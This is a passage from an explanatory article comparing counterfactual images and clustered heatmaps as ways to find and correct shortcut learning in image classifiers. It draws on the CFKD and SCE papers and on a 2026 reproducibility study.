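|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smile | Opacity of a copyright tag | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue (Camelyon17) | Hospital, visible as a colour cast | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Growth stage of a follicle | Size of the follicle | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

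CFKD did best on four of the five datasets, even without group labels. It also worked on the square and smile tasks when the shortcut matched the label in every picture. DFR and RR-ClArC cannot run in that case because the groups they need are empty.

CFKD also had help, because its teacher in these runs was a second network trained without the planted link, which stood in for a human expert. Bender and colleagues tried a human teacher on the square task too, with a weaker link between shortcut and label, and the classifier improved. When the teacher accepted or rejected pictures at random, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance, so the benefit comes from the teacher's judgement and not from the extra pictures.

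These scores show that the counterfactual images reached the shortcut, but not that a viewer would recognise it. A teacher can say that a follicle is still primordial without noticing that it has grown. The experiment did not test heatmaps, because P-ClArC and RR-ClArC received the group labels that clustered heatmaps would normally supply.

Bender and colleagues nevertheless justify their approach partly by arguing that attribution methods can miss a classifier's sensitivity to colour profile, rescaling or translation, and cannot highlight an absent feature. The claim about absent features is too strong for attribution in general, since a baseline that contains the missing detail can reveal it, as the wavelet example showed. The argument is convincing for an ordinary heatmap, though. Such a heatmap would probably highlight a follicle whether the classifier used its size or its cells. In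 Bender and colleagues' examples, the counterfactual images changed the follicle's size before the correction and its inner cells afterwards.

### Why the choice of counterfactual method matters

CFKD normally makes its counterfactual images with SCE, but Bender and colleagues also tried three older methods on three of the tasks.

| Task | Uncorrected | With ACE | With DiME | With FastDiME | With SCE |
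|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1% | 51.1% | 51.1% | 88.1% | 94.5% |
| Smile | 51.4% | 79.4% | 62.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3% | 55.3% | 48.4% | 50.8% | 78.7% |

ACE did as well as SCE when the shortcut was a tag in the corner, but achieved nothing when it was background brightness or a colour cast. People associate this weakness with heatmaps. Bender and colleagues say that some of the older methods favour features that cover few pixels, while others fail to converge or keep producing the same change. FastDiME did well on the square task even though it uses masks, but it did not help with the colour cast. A developer who tried only ACE could easily conclude that the tissue classifier had no shortcut.

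Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, explain what SCE does differently. They argue that earlier work concentrated too much on realistic pictures and small changes. A crude picture that clearly reveals what the classifier uses is worth more, in their view, than a polished one that does not. They set three goals, which they adapted from a 1993 paper on explaining expert systems:

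- Fidelity means that the change reflects how the classifier behaves in general. SCE follows the gradient of a smoothed copy of the classifier, because even realistic pictures can exploit a local quirk.
- Understandability means that only a few things change at once. SCE resets most of the picture to its original values at every step of the search, whereas ACE does so only at the end.
- Sufficiency means that the pictures together reveal all the important factors. SCE blocks the changes it has already used, so the next counterfactual image has to be different.

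The last goal matters most for finding shortcuts. Suppose an owl classifier gives a picture a score of 1 and switches to "gull" below 0. Brightening the dusk to daylight or reshaping the beak would each lower the score by 1.5, enough to switch the label. If the beak needs the smaller change, a search for the smallest change will alter the beak every time. The classifier would then look sensible to the developer, and repeating the search from another random starting point would probably not help. If the next search is not allowed to change the beak, it has to brighten the picture.

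The order in which SCE makes its counterfactual images could cause trouble with a global cue. SCE blocks changes both in the generator's coordinates and in the image's pixels, so if the first counterfactual changes the colour of the whole image, few pixels remain for the next one to change. This is consistent with the group's later admission that SCE's mechanisms break down when a global feature overlaps the others.

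### Clustered heatmaps and counterfactual images on the same classifiers

The 2026 *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared CFKD with the same four correction methods in nine settings. These were the five datasets above and a second version of each except Follicles. In the second versions, the shortcut was rare in one class and present about as often as absent in the other. Averaged over the nine settings, the uncorrected classifiers had a group accuracy of 64.7%. DFR raised this to 68.8%, Group DRO to 71.3%, P-ClArC to 75.2%, RR-ClArC to 78.9% and CFKD to 84.1%. CFKD came first in six settings and second in two.

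On the five settings that the two papers share, CFKD's scores are identical, so they probably come from the same runs. Group DRO's and P-ClArC's scores also match, and RR-ClArC's differ only on the square task, by one point. DFR's differ on four of the five settings. On Follicles, DFR scored 73.3% in the 2025 paper and 82.7% in the 2026 study, which cuts CFKD's lead over DFR from 10.6 points to 1.2. In the artificial settings, each small group had only 8 training images and 2 validation images, so choosing the best version of a model depended heavily on luck. The 2026 study also used only one type of network, two-class tasks, and one planted shortcut at a time.

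CFKD's most instructive failure was on the second version of Camelyon17, where average accuracy stayed at 75.4% and accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. DFR reached 81.8%. The researchers inspected the counterfactual images but could not find the fault. In some images the cells had changed, in others mainly the colour cast, and the changes did not look like adversarial noise. They conclude that judging such images may take deep expertise in the field. CFKD also needed the most computation of the methods, so they could not search widely for better settings.

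The study is also the closest thing to a direct test of heatmaps, because the researchers tried to obtain the group labels from them. They used Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), the clustering program that found the blue bands on the aeroplane photographs. For each picture $i$ it takes a list $h_i$ of importance values and computes the similarity of every two pictures:

$$s_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\|h_i-h_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

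Here $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Identical lists have a similarity of 1, and very different lists have a similarity near 0. Clusters of similar pictures should correspond to different ways the classifier reaches its answer. In a demonstration, half of the handwritten zeros were red, and the program separated the zeros the classifier recognised by colour from those it recognised by shape.

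The clustered values can come from a hidden layer instead of the pixels. Two cues that overlap in the picture may occupy different channels there, so the clusters can separate them although an ordinary heatmap could not. For background brightness in the square pictures, the clusters matched the true groups almost perfectly. The method worked poorly on the tissue pictures. In the second version of Camelyon17, it put about 67% of the healthy tissue pictures in the right hospital's group, compared with about 50% for guessing. For gender in the blond-hair task, it produced no usable clusters.

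Some of these failures may have revealed other shortcuts. In the blond-hair task, the program often grouped portraits by background colour, and in Camelyon17 it picked out images with a black bar across them. The bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue, so the classifier could have used it. The researchers had no labels for these cues and did not follow them up.

Attribution can therefore reveal reliance on brightness or colour, contrary to what the 2025 paper might lead readers to expect. But the researchers already knew which shortcut to look for. They tried many layers and settings, and usually had to draw the clusters by hand because automatic clustering almost never worked. They doubt that someone without their prior knowledge would get the same results. Clear-looking heatmaps did not lead to better clusters.

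Counterfactual images were more useful for gender, where CFKD raised the average from 72.7% to 79.1% in one version and from 76.2% to 87.2% in the other. When every picture of a class contains the shortcut, clustering would also probably have nothing to separate, because the classifier has only one way of recognising that class. A counterfactual image can still remove the shortcut if the generator can produce the result. The study's generators learned from the same biased pictures as the classifiers, usually with only 8 examples of each rare combination, and still produced images that helped.

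### What would make the comparison fair?

A comparison of counterfactual images and heatmaps should use both to explain the same classifier. Researchers should first show, through controlled changes, that the classifier uses the planted cue, because otherwise a heatmap that doesn't highlight the cue might be correct. They also need a group that sees only the classifier's predictions, since predictions alone worked nearly as well as counterfactual images in the animal study.

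A fair test needs viewers who do not know the cue. Sixt and colleagues did not tell people which properties were biased, but they named five to choose from. This is a big hint when the shortcut is something like sharpness or a colour cast, which most viewers would not think to mention. An open question, such as "What does this classifier use?", would be closer to a developer's situation. The dermatologists who audited the skin-cancer classifiers described the differences in their own words, but nobody had planted a cue, so there was no way to count what they missed.

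Measuring a tool's false alarms requires testing it on classifiers without the shortcut. Suppose that one tool leads people to report a shortcut in 80% of biased classifiers and 50% of clean ones, while another leads them to report one in 60% of biased classifiers and 10% of clean ones. If 10 out of 100 classifiers are biased, the first tool raises 53 alarms, of which 8 are correct, and the second raises 15, of which 6 are correct. Although the first tool finds more shortcuts, it would not be better for most developers.

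If 60% of viewers found a shortcut with one tool and 70% with the other, a study would need about 350 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Sixt and colleagues had 59 to 71 per group, so their study was likely to detect only large differences.

| Study | Both tools on the same cue | Viewers who did not know the cue | Check for false alarms |
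|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues, 200 people | Heatmaps only | Yes, in one group | Yes, with a normal model |
| Sixt and colleagues, 240 people | Counterfactual images only | Partly, with five properties to choose from | Yes, with two irrelevant properties |
| Bender and colleagues, paper on CFKD | Counterfactual images only | No, viewers did not look for it | No |
| Reproducibility study | Yes, with clustered heatmaps | No | No |

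None of these studies meets all three conditions, and none shows both tools to unsuspecting viewers with a purely global cue. Sixt and colleagues planted their colour bias on the animal and left the background unbiased. In the square pictures, the cue covers most of the image but not the square. Camelyon17 comes closest, because the colour cast tints the whole picture, and both tools had mixed results on it. Even this cue is not purely colour, since the hospitals may also differ in sharpness or tissue preparation, and a network could use any of these differences.
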